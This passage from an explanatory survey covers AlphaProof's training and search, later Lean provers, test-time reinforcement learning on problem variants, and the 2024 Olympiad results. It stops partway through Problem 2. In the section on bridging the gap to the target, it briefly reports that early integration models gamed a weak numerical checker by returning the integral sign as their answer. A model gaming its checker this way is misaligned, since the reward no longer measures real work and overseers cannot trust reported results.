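Lample and colleagues compared provers that loaded an updated model at different intervals. Those that updated more often learned faster and ended up better. This favours continuous training, but it does not show that tree search is better than writing whole proofs, because Polu's alternative could also update its model more often.

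Other experiments tested the effect of removing the value. Lample and colleagues removed it from both training and search, and their prover's success rate fell from 57.4% to 52.2% on held-out Metamath theorems and from 78.1% to 65.6% on mathematical identities. Wang and colleagues set the value to zero everywhere, but only during search. Their prover then solved 193 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F instead of 195, and its proofs were about one step longer on average.

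The second result is weak evidence against the value function. The prover had already trained on proofs it found with the value function's help, and miniF2F left little room for a better search to improve the score. With one sixteenth of the simulations, the full system still solved 188 problems.

*BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for a simpler search. Its prover still works tactic by tactic, but it has no value network. It always extends the partial proof whose tactics are most probable under the policy, with an adjustment so that long proofs are not at a disadvantage. Xin, Xi and colleagues point out that a value network would double the number of calls to the model. Their prover solved 70.8% of miniF2F, compared with 68.4% for the best earlier system in the paper's comparison, which used a value network. But the two systems differed in their models and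 training data, so the higher score may have little to do with the search. Kripner and Straka add that the prover did not split goals, and that a value estimate may be more useful in a search that does.

Comparisons with models that write whole proofs have similar problems. Wang and colleagues' prover, which has 1.7 billion parameters, solved 79.9% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, against 76.6% for a whole-proof model of the same size. But each of its attempts could use 8,192 simulations, and a separate model with 8 billion parameters selected relevant Mathlib theorems for it. With a simple rule-based selector instead, it solved 75.8%, slightly less than the whole-proof model. That test was somewhat unfair to the prover, which had trained with the other selector.

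In 2026, Jain and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison of two systems on 80 Putnam problems, giving both the same language model and the same budget of $3 per problem. One system wrote and revised Lean code in a single long conversation. The other kept a tree of goals and used a separate conversation for each goal. The tree system solved 96.3% of the problems at an average cost of $0.95, while the single-conversation system solved 80.0% at an average of $1.44. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter conversations, since the model did not have to keep rereading its work on other parts of the proof.

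This is good evidence for splitting a proof into separate goals. It is weaker evidence about AlphaProof's search, because each step in Jain and colleagues' tree is a whole conversation that may produce a long piece of proof. They also compared their tree with an agent that revises its work, whereas Polu meant a model that samples complete proofs and retrains on the successes. None of these experiments compares Polu's method with AlphaProof's kind of search using the same model, training data and computation. The AlphaProof supplement reports results for tree search but none for whole-proof sampling.

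Several systems now combine the two approaches. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) has a model write a whole proof, splits it into tactics, adds them to a tree and lets the model continue from any of them. *Compile to Compress* (2026) uses complete proofs as nodes and treats the choice between starting a new proof and repairing a failed one as a search problem. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a language model also considers the general direction of a proof before a second agent tries to extend it.

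Almost any language model can attempt to write a whole proof without modification, which is a practical advantage over tree search. Tree search needs training proofs broken into steps, a close connection to Lean and a good deal of additional software. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with tree search can match large language models when both use the same amount of computation. They released their data, code and trained model partly so that other researchers could investigate this.

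## Main training: choosing problems and learning from proofs

AlphaProof's search can only be as good as the tactics its network suggests. The network learned in three stages, first to predict mathematical text and code, then to imitate human Lean proofs, and finally to improve on proofs it had found itself. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives the size of each stage.

| Stage | Training data | Steps |
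|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 300 billion tokens | 3 million |
| Fine-tuning | 300,000 pairs of proof state and tactic from Mathlib | 500 |
| Reinforcement learning | AlphaProof's own proofs, plus 10% Mathlib pairs | 1 million |

At each step, the network adjusts its parameters to fit a batch of 4,096 examples.

### From text to tactics

According to *AlphaProof Paper*, the pre-training data contained only mathematics and code, without the general web text that most language models learn from. To learn as much as possible from a limited amount of text, the network was trained both to predict the next token and to fill in passages that the team had removed. It also saw the text many times. The encoder could read up to 1,024 tokens per example and the decoder could write up to 256. At those maximum lengths, three million steps would have covered 15.7 trillion tokens, or about 50 passes through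 the data.

Fine-tuning was tiny by comparison, with 500 steps that amount to about seven passes through the Mathlib pairs. *Alphaproof*, notes on a 2025 lecture in a Berkeley course, explains that this stage gave the prover a good starting point for choosing tactics.

AlphaZero could start from random moves, because even random chess games eventually end and produce a result to learn from. Random text is almost never a valid tactic, let alone a proof, so a prover that started the same way would find no proofs to train on.

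### Choosing a statement

In the third stage, which took several weeks before the contest, AlphaProof worked on its machine-translated statements. A scheduler, which the supplement calls the matchmaker, filled the role that an opponent has in self-play. It picked a statement, chose whether to attempt a proof or a disproof, and set the number of simulations for the search.

The matchmaker assigns a weight of 1 to interesting statements, 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to fully proved ones and 0 to disproved ones. The supplement does not define these labels, so it is unclear how an interesting statement differs from an undecided one.

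For example, suppose a stock of 1,000 statements has 50 interesting ones, 300 undecided, 550 fully proved and 100 disproved, and the matchmaker picks them in proportion to their weights. The total weight is 50 + 30 + 0.55 + 0 = 80.55. Interesting statements receive 62% of the attempts, although they make up only 5% of the stock. Undecided ones receive 37%, and fully proved ones, which are more than half the stock, receive less than 1%.

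As the prover improves, it fully proves more statements, which then almost disappear from training. Attempts shift to the remaining statements, so the average difficulty rises without anyone grading the problems in advance.

### Proving and disproving

In half of the attempts, the prover tried to disprove the statement by proving its negation. Most contest statements make a claim about all numbers that meet certain conditions, so a disproof usually consists of a counterexample and a check that it meets the conditions.

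A statement and its negation cannot both have a proof, so splitting attempts evenly between them means that about half of the attempts on any given statement are bound to fail. But many of the translations are false, and a prover that attempted only proofs would keep returning to them with larger and larger searches. A disproof sets the statement's weight to 0, which permanently removes it from training.

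Later systems show that this is effective at finding bad translations. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a machine-translated problem about four different primes below 100, which the prover showed was faulty by proving its negation. In *h1* (2026), Moalla, Rammal and colleagues ran a general language model on conjectures that people had written in Lean. The model found a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis.

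Disproving does not catch mistranslations that have a proof, such as those with contradictory assumptions or true statements about something else.

### Setting the search budget

The matchmaker gave a statement 250 simulations at first and multiplied this by 1.17 after each failure, up to a ceiling of 16,000. After n failures, the budget for the next search is therefore

min(16,000, 250 × 1.17ⁿ).

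The ceiling is 64 times the first budget. A statement reaches it after 27 failures, since 1.17²⁶ is about 59 and 1.17²⁷ is about 69.

| Failures so far | Simulations in the next search | Simulations already spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 5 | 548 | 1,754 |
| 10 | 1,202 | 5,598 |
| 20 | 5,776 | 32,508 |
| 27 | 16,000 | 100,508 |

AlphaProof solves easy problems within the first few searches, which takes very little compute. One attempt at each of the 80 million statements that Nature Asia reports would take at most 20 billion simulations. Starting with a budget of 16,000 simulations per statement would raise that limit to 1.28 trillion.

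Harder problems take more simulations under this rule than they would with a large budget from the start. Suppose a proof takes 2,000 simulations to find and smaller searches always miss it. The budget first passes 2,000 after 14 failures, when the prover has already used about 11,800 simulations. A single large search could have stopped after 2,000. However, the prover may improve between attempts and then need fewer simulations than it would have at first. Disproof attempts complicate this further because the supplement does not specify whether they share a failure count with proof attempts.

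Starting with small searches saves compute on statements that the prover cannot settle at all. One search at the maximum budget uses as much compute as first attempts at 64 different statements. The notes in *AlphaProof Paper* say the prover starts small so that, early in training, it solves easy problems and does not waste time on impossible ones.

Later in training, the impossible statements come to use a lot of compute. An undecided statement at the ceiling has a tenth of an interesting statement's weight, but a search on it uses 64 times as many simulations as a first attempt. On average, it therefore uses 6.4 times as many simulations as an interesting statement that the prover has not yet tried. There may be a further limit on these simulations, because the supplement also lists two matchmaker settings, `trust_count` and `trust_count_proved`, without defining them.

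Many of these unsolved statements may be mistranslations that are not worth solving. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that people checked a sample of the unsolved problems in existing Lean collections and found that over 80% were translated incorrectly. AlphaProof used a different translator, so its share may have been lower, but any prover that keeps the statements it fails to solve will gradually accumulate incorrect ones.

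### What a found proof teaches

In Google DeepMind's brief description of the learning rule, each verified proof reinforces the language model. Each tactic in a proof provides one training example. The policy learns to give that tactic a higher probability in the same or a similar proof state, and the value function learns how much of the proof remained at that point.

The induction proof of n + k ≤ m + k from the background section has four tactics. If the value counts the tactics on the longest remaining branch, as AlphaProof's appears to, the proof gives these examples:

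| Proof state | Tactic for the policy to learn | Tactics remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The whole theorem | induction on k | 3 |
| The case k = 0 | `exact` | 1 |
| The step from k to k + 1 | rewriting with a library theorem | 2 |
| The step after rewriting | `exact` | 1 |

One success on a hard theorem can therefore also help with easier ones, since it includes examples of the smaller goals along the way.

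The prover learns from every tactic in a proof, whether or not the proof needed it. In AlphaProof's proof of Problem A3 of the 2016 Putnam competition, one tactic splits the argument into two cases, according to whether any real numbers exist. The next tactic closes the case in which none do. Lean accepts these steps because they are valid, even though they are pointless, and the learning rule then makes them slightly more likely in future. The value partly counteracts this, because it favours states with fewer tactics to come.

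AlphaProof stored its examples in a replay buffer, a large pool from which training draws at random. The buffer held 60 million pairs, 200 times as many as the Mathlib set. A batch therefore contains steps from many different proofs, so a run of successes on similar problems does not dominate it.

In training, the policy's error has a weight of 1 and the value's error a weight of 0.001, according to the supplement. The layers shared by both outputs therefore presumably learned mostly from the policy's task, choosing tactics.

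### Why a tenth of the data stayed human

About 410 of the 4,096 examples in each batch came from Mathlib, so over a million steps, training used each human pair about 1,400 times. When the buffer was full, training drew each human pair about 22 times as often as each pair from AlphaProof's own proofs.

The human examples probably served to stop the prover from forgetting what it had learned in fine-tuning, since after so many repetitions it could learn little new from them. Contest problems use a narrow part of mathematics, and a prover that trains only on its own successes will repeat the tactics that have worked for it before. Mathlib also has theorems from algebra, analysis and topology, along with the tactics people use to prove them.

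The supplement does not explain the choice, but it would address a problem that other teams have described. Lin and colleagues found that late in training their prover became more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 32, because its attempts had become too similar. They averaged the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from, which restored some of the variety.

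Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL …*, went further with BFS-Prover-V2, the successor to the prover that searched without a value network. When progress stalls, the current prover solves all its past problems again, often with shorter proofs. The team discards most of the steps in these proofs and trains a fresh model on the rest. The new model does worse at first, then overtakes the old one. The process also removes many of the pointless steps in the earlier proofs.

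### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

Of the later training methods, the one Xin and colleagues used for BFS-Prover-V2 is closest to AlphaProof's. It alternates between tree search and training, with about 3 million machine-translated statements and roughly ten million searches in each round. AlphaProof's matchmaker selects whole problems, whereas Xin and colleagues select single tactics. They leave out tactics to which the model already assigned a very high probability, since training on these adds nothing. They also leave out those with the lowest probability, because their case studies showed that these were often needlessly complicated rather than clever.

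Most other teams trained models that write longer pieces of Lean and chose problems by the model's success rate. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had two models attempt every problem eight times and, for each model, kept the problems it solved one to four times. This left only 3,800 problems for one model and 1,700 for the other. Lin and colleagues kept problems with a success rate above 0 and up to 75%. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) dropped problems that its starting model had proved more than three times or could not prove with any kind of prompt.

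The learning rule explains why these teams avoided the extremes. Ji and colleagues' method compares several attempts at the same problem and gives each attempt the score

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

where R is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores 2.65 and each failure scores −0.38, so the model shifts strongly towards the successful proof. If seven succeed, each scores only 0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from.

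AlphaProof can learn from a single proof without comparing it to other attempts, so a proof found after 20 failures is still a full training example. It therefore makes sense to keep unsolved problems and search longer each time. The later teams dropped these problems so that training would take less compute.

When their prover fails, Lin and colleagues use Lean's `extract_goal` command to turn the goals left open in the failed proof into new, usually easier problems. They also add the negation of each one, because the failed proof may have led to a false goal. A language model also writes simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. AlphaProof generates related problems too, but it does so during test-time reinforcement learning, for one target problem at a time.

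Problems filtered only once, before training, can become too easy as the model improves. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the share of training attempts that succeeded rose from about 50% to nearly 90% in a little over 1,000 steps, by which time most of the problems were easy for the model. The matchmaker's weights change as AlphaProof solves problems, so it could keep moving to harder ones until it ran out of them.

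Some teams also use failed proofs in training. *Compile to Compress* has the prover repair its latest failed attempt until it succeeds or runs out of budget, then trains it on the successful repairs together with proofs that worked the first time. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean to find the first error in a failed proof, then gives one score to the tactics before the error and another to the faulty tactic and everything after it. With 64 attempts per problem, this method raised one model's success rate on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%, but made no real difference on ProofNet, a benchmark of university mathematics (19.1% before and 19.0% after).

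Ji and colleagues also tried rewards based on Lean's detailed feedback, but the results were not good, and they returned to rewards based on whether the proof succeeded or failed. The benefit of scoring individual steps therefore seems small and seems to depend on the set-up.

Estimates of what reinforcement learning adds vary even more. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) first trains on example proofs ordered from easy to hard, and finds that reinforcement learning afterwards brings only modest gains. Ji and colleagues' two models gained 3.2 and 2.0 percentage points on miniF2F. Both were already strong provers, whereas AlphaProof had only had brief training on Mathlib, so it had more left to learn. But the gain is not always small for a strong prover. *Seed-Prover 1.5* also built on a capable prover, and after reinforcement learning the model alone solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems, compared with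 331 for its predecessor's much more elaborate system.

By late 2026, a general model could also prove theorems in Lean without being trained specifically for that task. *Eureka* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight general model, access to Lean and repeated attempts. The model proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean.

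## Test-time reinforcement learning on variants of one problem

When a search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can continue training on variants of that problem. In machine learning, "test time" is the stage when people use a trained system on new problems. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaProof ran its training loop at this stage during the 2024 contest, generating variations of a problem and learning from their proofs until it found a full solution.

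The method works as follows:

1. The system generates many variants of the target problem as Lean statements.
2. The prover searches for proofs of the variants and of the target.
3. The network trains on every proof that Lean accepts.
4. The improved network tries the remaining statements again, with larger search budgets.
5. The run ends when the prover finds a proof of the target, or when the compute runs out.

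### Why not simply search for longer?

A longer search with fixed weights samples more tactics but doesn't change the probability the network gives each one. Suppose a proof needs four unusual tactics, and the network generates each of them 5% of the time. With six samples per proof state, the chance of getting all four is about 0.5%. If training on variants raises the 5% to 30%, that chance rises to 61%. The old network would need about 42 samples at each of the four states to do as well. It would also waste many samples on other states, because the four that matter are not known in advance.

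Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, argued that separate searches are wasteful because they share no information. Even within one search tree, work on a difficult type of subgoal in one branch doesn't help with the same type in another. Storing solved goals helps only when exactly the same goal comes up again, while training also helps with similar goals, wherever they appear. Rute thought this benefit would justify the computation needed for training once a prover spends hours or days on a single problem.

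### A different method with the same name

Hubert and colleagues abbreviate test-time reinforcement learning to TTRL. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a method without a proof checker. The model answers each question 64 times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. The model trains on all of a benchmark's questions together, without generated variants.

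Rewarding the majority answer raised one model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, from 12.9% to 40.2%. But if 40 of the 64 answers agree on the same wrong number, training makes the model more likely to give that number. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is generally no way to identify this bias without outside supervision. *TTVS* (2026) uses the same majority reward.

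AlphaProof has outside supervision from Lean, which rejects a wrong proof no matter how often the network produces it. Voting would also be hard to use with proofs, since two correct proofs of the same theorem can look completely different.

### Kinds of variant

Most of the public evidence about AlphaProof's variants concerns special cases. According to Rute's summary of a podcast interview, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave the examples of proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound. Kevin Lacker, another participant in Rute's discussion, compared this to a person trying n = 1, 2 and 3 before the general case.

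Other systems use other kinds of variants. *Aristotle* generates lemmas, intermediate statements that might help prove the target. *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) has a language model alter integrals, for instance by lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. *Pythagoras-Prover* makes structured changes to Lean statements, but uses the results in ordinary training, where they expanded a collection of about 800,000 examples roughly 2.5-fold. In the discussion that Wieser started, Andy Jiang guessed that AlphaProof might also train on possible subgoals. Generalizations could be useful too, because a stronger statement is sometimes easier to prove, but none of these accounts mentions them.

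The following example is invented. Suppose the target is to prove, for all positive real numbers a, b and c, that

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2.

Four possible variants are:

| Kind | Variant | What a proof could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Special case | Set b = a, so the claim becomes 2a/(a + c) + c/(2a) ≥ 3/2 | Multiply out the fractions, then use (a − c)² ≥ 0 |
| Altered condition | Add the assumption a + b + c = 1 | Bound each fraction separately, starting with a/(1 − a) ≥ (9a − 1)/4 |
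| Lemma | (x + y + z)(1/x + 1/y + 1/z) ≥ 9 for positive x, y and z | A fact that proves the target if x = b + c, y = c + a and z = a + b |
| Generalization | a/(b + kc) + b/(c + ka) + c/(a + kb) ≥ 3/(1 + k) for every k > 0 | The whole target, which is the case k = 1 |

The special case shows how an easy proof can help with a harder one. Multiplying out its fractions leaves only (a − c)² ≥ 0. Doing the same to the target leaves

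(a + b)(a − b)² + (b + c)(b − c)² + (c + a)(c − a)² ≥ 0,

which is true because every term is non-negative. A network that has just learned to multiply out and then pass the square of a difference to `nlinarith` is more likely to try this with all three squares.

A proof under the altered condition a + b + c = 1 leaves only a scaling step, because multiplying a, b and c by the same number does not change the left side of the target. By contrast, the variant a = b = c = 1 reduces to 3/2 ≥ 3/2, and the prover would learn almost nothing from it.

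### Learning before the target has a proof

If every search on the target fails, the target provides no finished proof to train on. Jiang was puzzled that reinforcement learning could work in this situation. Jason Rute replied with a list of signals that a prover can still use.

A tactic that produces an error gives a negative signal, and one that closes a subgoal gives a positive one. If the prover splits the target into three subgoals and proves only two, the attempt fails, but the prover now has correct proofs of two smaller statements, and the same or similar subgoals may come up in the next attempt.

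The search also updates its value estimates, and the network can learn from these. Rute's example is the tactic `intro n`, which names a variable. A language model may also suggest `intro m`, which does the same thing with another name, so exploring both wastes effort. If the search gives the duplicate a low value, training on that value can teach the network not to suggest it again. Finally, the variants provide complete proofs.

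Google DeepMind's announcement confirms only that AlphaProof learned from proofs of variants. Rute wrote before the technical details came out and offered the other signals as possibilities.

A failed check is a less reliable signal than a successful one, because a valid proof can fail by running out of time. When Kim and Yun gave Lean only five seconds to check each proof during training, even fairly simple proofs often timed out, and the model received too few useful rewards. A 15-second limit gave the best overall results.

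Rute knew of only one earlier paper that used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem, *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021). Its experiments, though, trained on many theorems, 80% of a set of 1,342 from the library of HOL4, another proof checker. *TacticZero* is a forerunner because it used rewards for partial progress, which let it learn without any human proofs.

In *TacticZero*, the prover earns 0.1 points for a step that produces new subgoals and 0.2 for a step that solves one, and loses 0.1 for any other step. A finished proof earns 5 points, or 15 if the prover seldom proves the theorem. A failed attempt loses 5 points. Without this penalty, the prover could score well by producing subgoals endlessly. An attempt that produces new subgoals at all 50 permitted steps earns 5 points and then loses 5 for failing, if one ignores the small discount on later rewards.

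The prover may also find a difficult proof by luck and then fail to find it again. When this happens, Wu and colleagues train it on one of its five most recent proofs of that theorem. Their system proved 132 of the 268 test theorems, compared with 112 for three conventional automated provers combined.

### How the settings differ from main training

The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives separate settings for the two kinds of training:

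| Setting | Main training | Test-time reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supervised examples | 10% | 25% |
| Source of supervised examples | Mathlib | Mathlib and samples from the main-training model |
| Size of replay buffer | 60 million pairs | 20 million pairs |
| Simulations in the first search | 250 | 125 |
| Budget multiplier after each failure | 1.17 | 2 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |

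The network imitates supervised examples whatever problem it is working on. These examples probably keep it from forgetting its general skills, which is a greater risk here because the variants of one problem cover so little mathematics. Samples from the main-training model would also help it retain proof methods it found earlier.

The search budget after n failures is 125 × 2ⁿ simulations. It starts at half the main-training budget but grows much faster, reaching 16,000 simulations after seven failures, compared with 27 in main training. A proof that takes 2,000 simulations to find therefore fits within the budget after four failures instead of 14.

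Increasing the search budget after failures suits a pool of easy variants and one very hard target, because the target soon gets a large search. But the network has fewer chances to improve before the searches require much more compute. The supplement gives no upper limit on the search budget for test-time training, and ten failures would raise it to 128,000 simulations. It also does not specify whether every problem receives the full 2.5 million training steps.

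### The cost of a separate run for each problem

Main training is done once and benefits every later problem, whereas test-time training must be repeated for each new problem. Hubert and colleagues report results for test-time training at 50 and 500 TPU-days per problem. At 50 TPU-days each, a hundred problems would take 5,000 TPU-days.

Simonds and Yoshiyama restore the original weights after each problem, so nothing the model learns on one problem carries over to the next. They point out that many machines could work on different variants at the same time. That would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

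### Bridging the gap to the target

The variants also have to be easy enough to solve and close enough to the target to be useful. Simonds and Yoshiyama tested the first requirement with a small language model that could solve 1% of a set of 100 university-level integrals. When they trained it on ten other integrals of similar difficulty, its accuracy never rose above 3% and fell to zero within 30 training steps. When they instead trained it on about 500 variants of each of those ten integrals, its accuracy reached 82%. They did this training before test time, but test-time variants serve the same purpose.

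The test-time experiment used a larger model and the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university contest with 20 integrals. Training on variants of past exam questions had already raised the model's score from 50% to 73%. For each integral it still could not solve, the researchers generated about 800 variants and trained the model on them for up to 100 steps. This solved three or four more integrals and raised the score to 90%. The successful runs took between 3 and 30 steps.

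The same method solved none of these extra integrals when applied to the original model, without the earlier training on past exams. Test-time training therefore seems to need a model that already has most of the relevant skills, which AlphaProof's long main training would have provided.

Controlling the difficulty of variants is hard. Simonds and Yoshiyama asked for 70% of the variants to be easier and 30% to be equally difficult, but some turned out much harder than their originals. In the experiments with the smaller model, about 8% were effectively unsolvable. Even their illustration of progressively simpler variants has this problem. Its first simplification of the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) is the integral of x²/(x⁴ + 1), which takes considerably more work. The original's denominator is (x² + 1)², so its integrand reduces to 1/(x² + 1), which has a standard integral.

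Variants can also become too easy. Simonds and Yoshiyama found that variants of variants of variants were trivial and had little to do with the original problem, so they stopped at two levels for the contest problems.

Simonds and Yoshiyama's checker was also weaker than Lean. It compared each answer with a numerical integral around five random points. Early models learned to exploit the check by returning the integral sign itself as the answer, so filters had to be added to block this. Simonds and Yoshiyama suggested Lean as a more rigorous checker for applying the method to proofs.

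### Later systems that train at test time

Aristotle, the 2025 prover from the company Harmonic, uses test-time training with lemmas instead of variants of the problem. A language model writes an informal proof of the target, divides it into short lemmas and translates them into Lean. The prover then tries to prove the lemmas and the target. If the target remains unproved, the system retrains the prover on records of these searches and tries again. The language model can also revise the list of lemmas, keeping those already proved and proposing new ones.

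Lemmas have a clear advantage over special cases, because the prover can use a proved lemma directly in the final proof. Harmonic also found that training on the lemmas of one proof plan improved the prover's attempts at the lemmas of another. This training was especially useful for new definitions with few library theorems about them, where the prover had to learn how to combine basic commands. *Aristotle* produced formal solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad.

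In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a single problem without variants. They can do this because their problems have a continuous score, such as a program's running time or the accuracy of a numerical bound. A slightly better attempt gets a slightly higher reward, so the model can improve gradually. A Lean proof of the target problem either passes or fails, and AlphaProof's variants provide the intermediate steps that a continuous score would.

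The method also favors the best attempts, because only the best solution matters. It weights an attempt with reward R in proportion to e^(βR), where a larger β favors high-reward attempts more strongly. With β = 10, an attempt with reward 0.9 counts 2.7 times as much as one with reward 0.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which can lead a model to produce safe, mediocre solutions.

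A model that trains on one problem may also keep producing similar attempts. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to encourage exploration. The paper compares diversity on two problems, and on both the model wrote more varied code than under Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method at every stage shown.

### Learning or extra compute?

Test-time training uses a lot of compute, so a better result does not by itself show that the learning helped. AlphaProof's solve rates were generally higher with test-time training, but the smallest budget for it was 100 times the largest budget the supplement lists for search alone. The supplement has no comparison at equal compute. According to Rute, Kohli said in the podcast that earlier approaches could not have solved the contest problems even with months of computing. Rute took this as a sign that training on variants was AlphaProof's main advance, but AlphaProof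 also differed from those approaches in other ways.

In a more direct comparison, Harmonic reports that before the 2025 Olympiad, *Aristotle* with test-time training solved difficult problems that its base model could not solve with the same search budget. But Harmonic gives no figures, and the search budget does not include the compute used for test-time training.

Simonds and Yoshiyama found that their method solved more integrals than 100 plain attempts at each one. But 100 training steps at their batch size of 128 involve at least 12,800 attempts at variants, so the plain attempts used far less compute.

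The table compares Yuksekgonul and colleagues' full method with independent attempts by the unchanged model. Both started from the same model and had 25,600 attempts per problem.

| Problem | Independent attempts | With test-time training | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
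| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Program for an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |

The full method beat independent attempts in every comparison, by a wide margin on the chip program. But it lets the model start from its earlier solutions, while independent attempts start from scratch, so learning may not account for the whole difference. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, a program that reuses earlier solutions without changing the model's weights, on the three mathematical problems. OpenEvolve did better than independent attempts on the two autocorrelation inequalities and worse on the Erdős problem, and the trained model beat it on all three. This is evidence that learning helps, although a length limit cut off many of OpenEvolve's answers. A training run cost about $500 per problem.

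A system can also carry information from one attempt to the next without changing the model's weights. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that records lessons from earlier attempts in an external memory and uses them to guide later ones. The paper presents this as a more efficient alternative to test-time training for scientific discovery. A similar memory might give a Lean prover some of the benefits Rute described without a separate training run for every theorem.

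## The 2024 contest run, problem by problem

The 2024 Olympiad took place in Bath, England, in July, with 609 contestants. The organizers gave the six problems to Google DeepMind, whose two programs solved four of them.

| Problem | Area | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | 0 |
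| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 7 |

### From the exam paper to a graded proof

For AlphaProof, people first translated each problem by hand into a single Lean theorem with all its conditions listed as assumptions. Joseph Myers, who had written his own Lean versions of the problems, preferred to define a problem's objects separately before stating the theorem.

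The three problems that AlphaProof solved all ask for an answer as well as a proof. In the discussion Wieser started, Floris van Doorn guessed that the translators had left a blank for the answer in the Lean statement. For Problem 1, the statement would be that the set of numbers with the required property equals a set still to be filled in. Wieser confirmed this and added that the team had stopped AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed the type of the equation.

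This mattered to the mathematicians in the discussion because finding the answer is often a good part of solving an Olympiad problem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote that the claim would have deserved to be ripped to shreds if people had supplied the answers. The published proofs misled some readers on this point because they show each statement with its answer already filled in.

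According to Jason Rute's summary of David Silver's talk, Gemini proposed the answers and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Timothy Gowers, one of the two graders, wrote in posts after the announcement that the system generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent. It ruled out many with simple counterexamples and then worked on a small shortlist. The announcement credits Alex Davies and Daniel Zheng with leading the answer-finding part of the project.

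AlphaProof then searched for proofs and trained on variants of each problem. Rute could not tell from the talk whether the system generated the variants before or after Gemini proposed its answers.

After Lean accepted the proofs, the team's Lean experts added comments to explain the code, because the proofs were hard to follow without them. Gowers, a Fields medallist who had won an Olympiad gold, and Myers, who had won two Olympiad golds, graded the four solutions under the Olympiad's rules and gave each full marks.

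Since the kernel had already checked AlphaProof's three proofs, a person only had to judge whether each Lean statement matched its problem and whether the answer was proper. AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 has some pointless steps, but Van Doorn thought a contestant who handed in something like it would get full marks, because Olympiad graders usually forgive irrelevant material when the correct argument is also there.

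### Problem 1: the even integers

Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to an integer, so ⌊2.9⌋ = 2 and ⌊−π⌋ = −4. The answer is that α must be an even integer.

A wrong guess is often easy to reject here. If Gemini proposed all integers, for example, AlphaProof could reject it with α = 1 and n = 2, because the sum 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2.

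The Lean statement is an equality between two sets, so a proof has to show that every even integer works and that no other number does. The first part is short. If α = 2k for an integer k, no term needs rounding, so the sum is 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n.

The second part takes an idea. Adding an even integer 2k to α adds kn(n + 1) to the sum, which doesn't affect whether the sum is a multiple of n. By subtracting a suitable even integer, one can therefore replace α with a number β that is greater than −1 and at most 1. It is enough to show that every such β except 0 fails:

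- If β = 1, the sum for n = 2 is 3, as above.
- If β is between 0 and 1, take the first n for which nβ is at least 1. The earlier terms are all 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1. Since n is at least 2, this is not a multiple of n.
- If β is between −1 and 0, take the first n for which nβ is less than −1. The n − 1 earlier terms are all −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(n + 1). This is not a multiple of n either, again because n is at least 2.

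For instance, α = 4.3 gives β = 0.3, and the fourth multiple of 0.3 is the first to reach 1. The original sum for n = 4 is 4 + 8 + 12 + 17 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

This is a proof for people. A Lean proof must also justify each rounding step and the existence of a "first n".

### Problem 2: the pair (1, 1)

Problem 2 is to find all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a has the same value g for all n from some point on.

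The pair (1, 1) works because both expressions equal 2 for every n, and no other pair works. As with Problem 1, simple checks rule out many wrong guesses. For example, a = b = 2 rules out the guess that every pair with a = b works, since both expressions then equal 2ⁿ + 2, which keeps growing.

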